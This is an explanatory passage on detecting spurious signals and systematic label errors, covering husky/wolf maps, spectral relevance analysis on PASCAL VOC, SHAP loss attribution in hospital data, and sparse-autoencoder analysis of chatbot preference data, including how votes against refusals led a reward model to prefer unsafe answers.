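The low values for an unknown tag show that three of the methods produced rather different maps for the two networks. A developer with only one network couldn't use this difference as a warning, because they would have no normal maps for comparison. A map of an image without a tag also can't highlight the tag. The researchers therefore advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion, by examining maps that explain the class linked to the suspected signal on images that contain it. For the huskies, this means looking at maps for "wolf" on photographs with snow.

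The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use, on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. Only some were told about possible spurious signals. Without this information, no group clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanations they saw. Among those who were told, people who saw SmoothGrad maps still gave it a median rating of 3, and only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone must already have thought of the concept.

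Ranking training examples by influence has the same limitation. The most influential training images contained the signal more often when the researchers started from a test image that also contained it. A developer who looked up the most influential examples for a husky in snow might therefore see many snowy photographs labelled "wolf", but would probably not find them by starting from a husky on grass.

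### Grouping similar maps

One way to find an unsuspected pattern is to compare many maps at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that looking at single heat maps cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, instead group the maps with a method called spectral relevance analysis:

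1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong connections.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for a large gap between successive values. The gap suggests how many separate groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person.

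Suppose four photographs are labelled "wolf". The attribution maps for two of them highlight the animal, and the maps for the other two highlight the snow. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Spectral clustering usually uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative similarities elsewhere. Its eigenvalues here are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large gap after the second value suggests two groups, and a person can look at one or two photographs from each.

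Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. For an older type of image classifier, it found four groups of maps for the horse images. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which had previously gone unnoticed.

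The researchers confirmed the fault by changing the images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". This check matters because a map can highlight a feature that a model ignores, as the false alarms above show.

The method also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which in aeroplane images was mostly plain blue because of the sky. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method with a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate, which can help people decide where to look first.

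A group of "wolf" maps that highlight snow would lead a person to the mislabelled huskies. Huskies mislabelled at random would probably not form a group, because their maps share nothing that sets them apart.

### Attributing the loss to features

A developer can also attribute the loss to features and track the scores over time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tests this with boosted decision trees that predict how long hospital procedures take. The researchers trained the model on one year of data and applied it to the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13.

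The average loss did not reveal the error. The researchers then used SHAP to divide each procedure's loss among its features. A feature gets a negative score if it lowers the loss and a positive score if it raises the loss. The plot for room 6 changed clearly where the swap began.

This error was in an input. The target labels, which were the recorded durations of the procedures, were still correct. Wrong durations for procedures in room 6 could have produced a similar plot, so someone would have had to check the records to find out whether the input or the label was wrong.

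The method also found two problems that the researchers had not created. The score for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time because of a configuration problem in the electronic medical records. The score for atrial fibrillation, a heart condition, rose gradually as new technology and staffing changed how long its treatment took, which left the model out of date even though the data were correct.

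The hospital model had learned from data recorded before the swap, but attributing the loss can be misleading if a model has already learned from systematic label errors. In the husky example, the snow input lowers the loss on each wrong label from 1.31 to 0.01, so it would look like a useful feature. A model trained earlier on correct labels would have a high loss on the mislabelled huskies, but if it ignored snow, snow would get no score. The developer would then have to compare the losses of photographs with and without snow.

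### Systematic errors in preference data

Preference labels can also contain systematic errors. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features of the answers that predict which one people preferred. Its method works on the data directly rather than attributing a trained model's output to parts of one input.

They first convert both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data with a few active features at a time, then describes the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model gives each feature a short description. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature z changes the probability that the first answer wins:

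P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in length. The labels enter only at this last step.

One of the seven datasets the method was applied to is LMArena, where users vote on answers from two chatbots. The feature with the largest effect there was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In pairs with high values of this feature, the refusal was usually the appropriate response to a toxic request. The other answer often contained unsafe content, but users mostly voted for it.

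The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest values. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the changed data, and tested both on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while performance on the other parts, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

Guessing would give 25% on the safety questions, so the original model did far worse than chance. It had evidently learned to prefer unsafe answers, much as the husky model learned to associate snow with the label "wolf". Ranking the pairs by this model's loss would probably have flagged those in which the user voted for a refusal.

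Whether the original votes were errors depends on the data's purpose. They may accurately record what the users wanted, but they are wrong for a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests. Other datasets record the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, an older set of human comparisons, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also looks for concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers before training begins. Users can then decide which of these concepts the model should learn, and the developer changes the data or the reward to match. The paper reports that this process finds undesirable signals in existing preference data and reduces unintended learning.

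### Deciding whether the labels are wrong

A strong link between a feature and a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the users' questions, which is a likelier explanation than hostility to the topic. Switching those labels would have rewarded irrelevant answers. It would be better to collect comparisons in which sustainability is relevant, so that a model doesn't learn to avoid the topic everywhere.

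The tagged horse photographs in PASCAL VOC did show horses, so their labels were correct, although the tags needed to be removed or added to other classes. Even if every snowy photograph labelled "wolf" showed a wolf, a model could learn to rely on snow, and its maps could look the same as those of the model trained on mislabelled huskies. The map shows at most which feature the model uses. Someone who can tell a husky from a wolf has to look at the animals to find out whether the labels are wrong.
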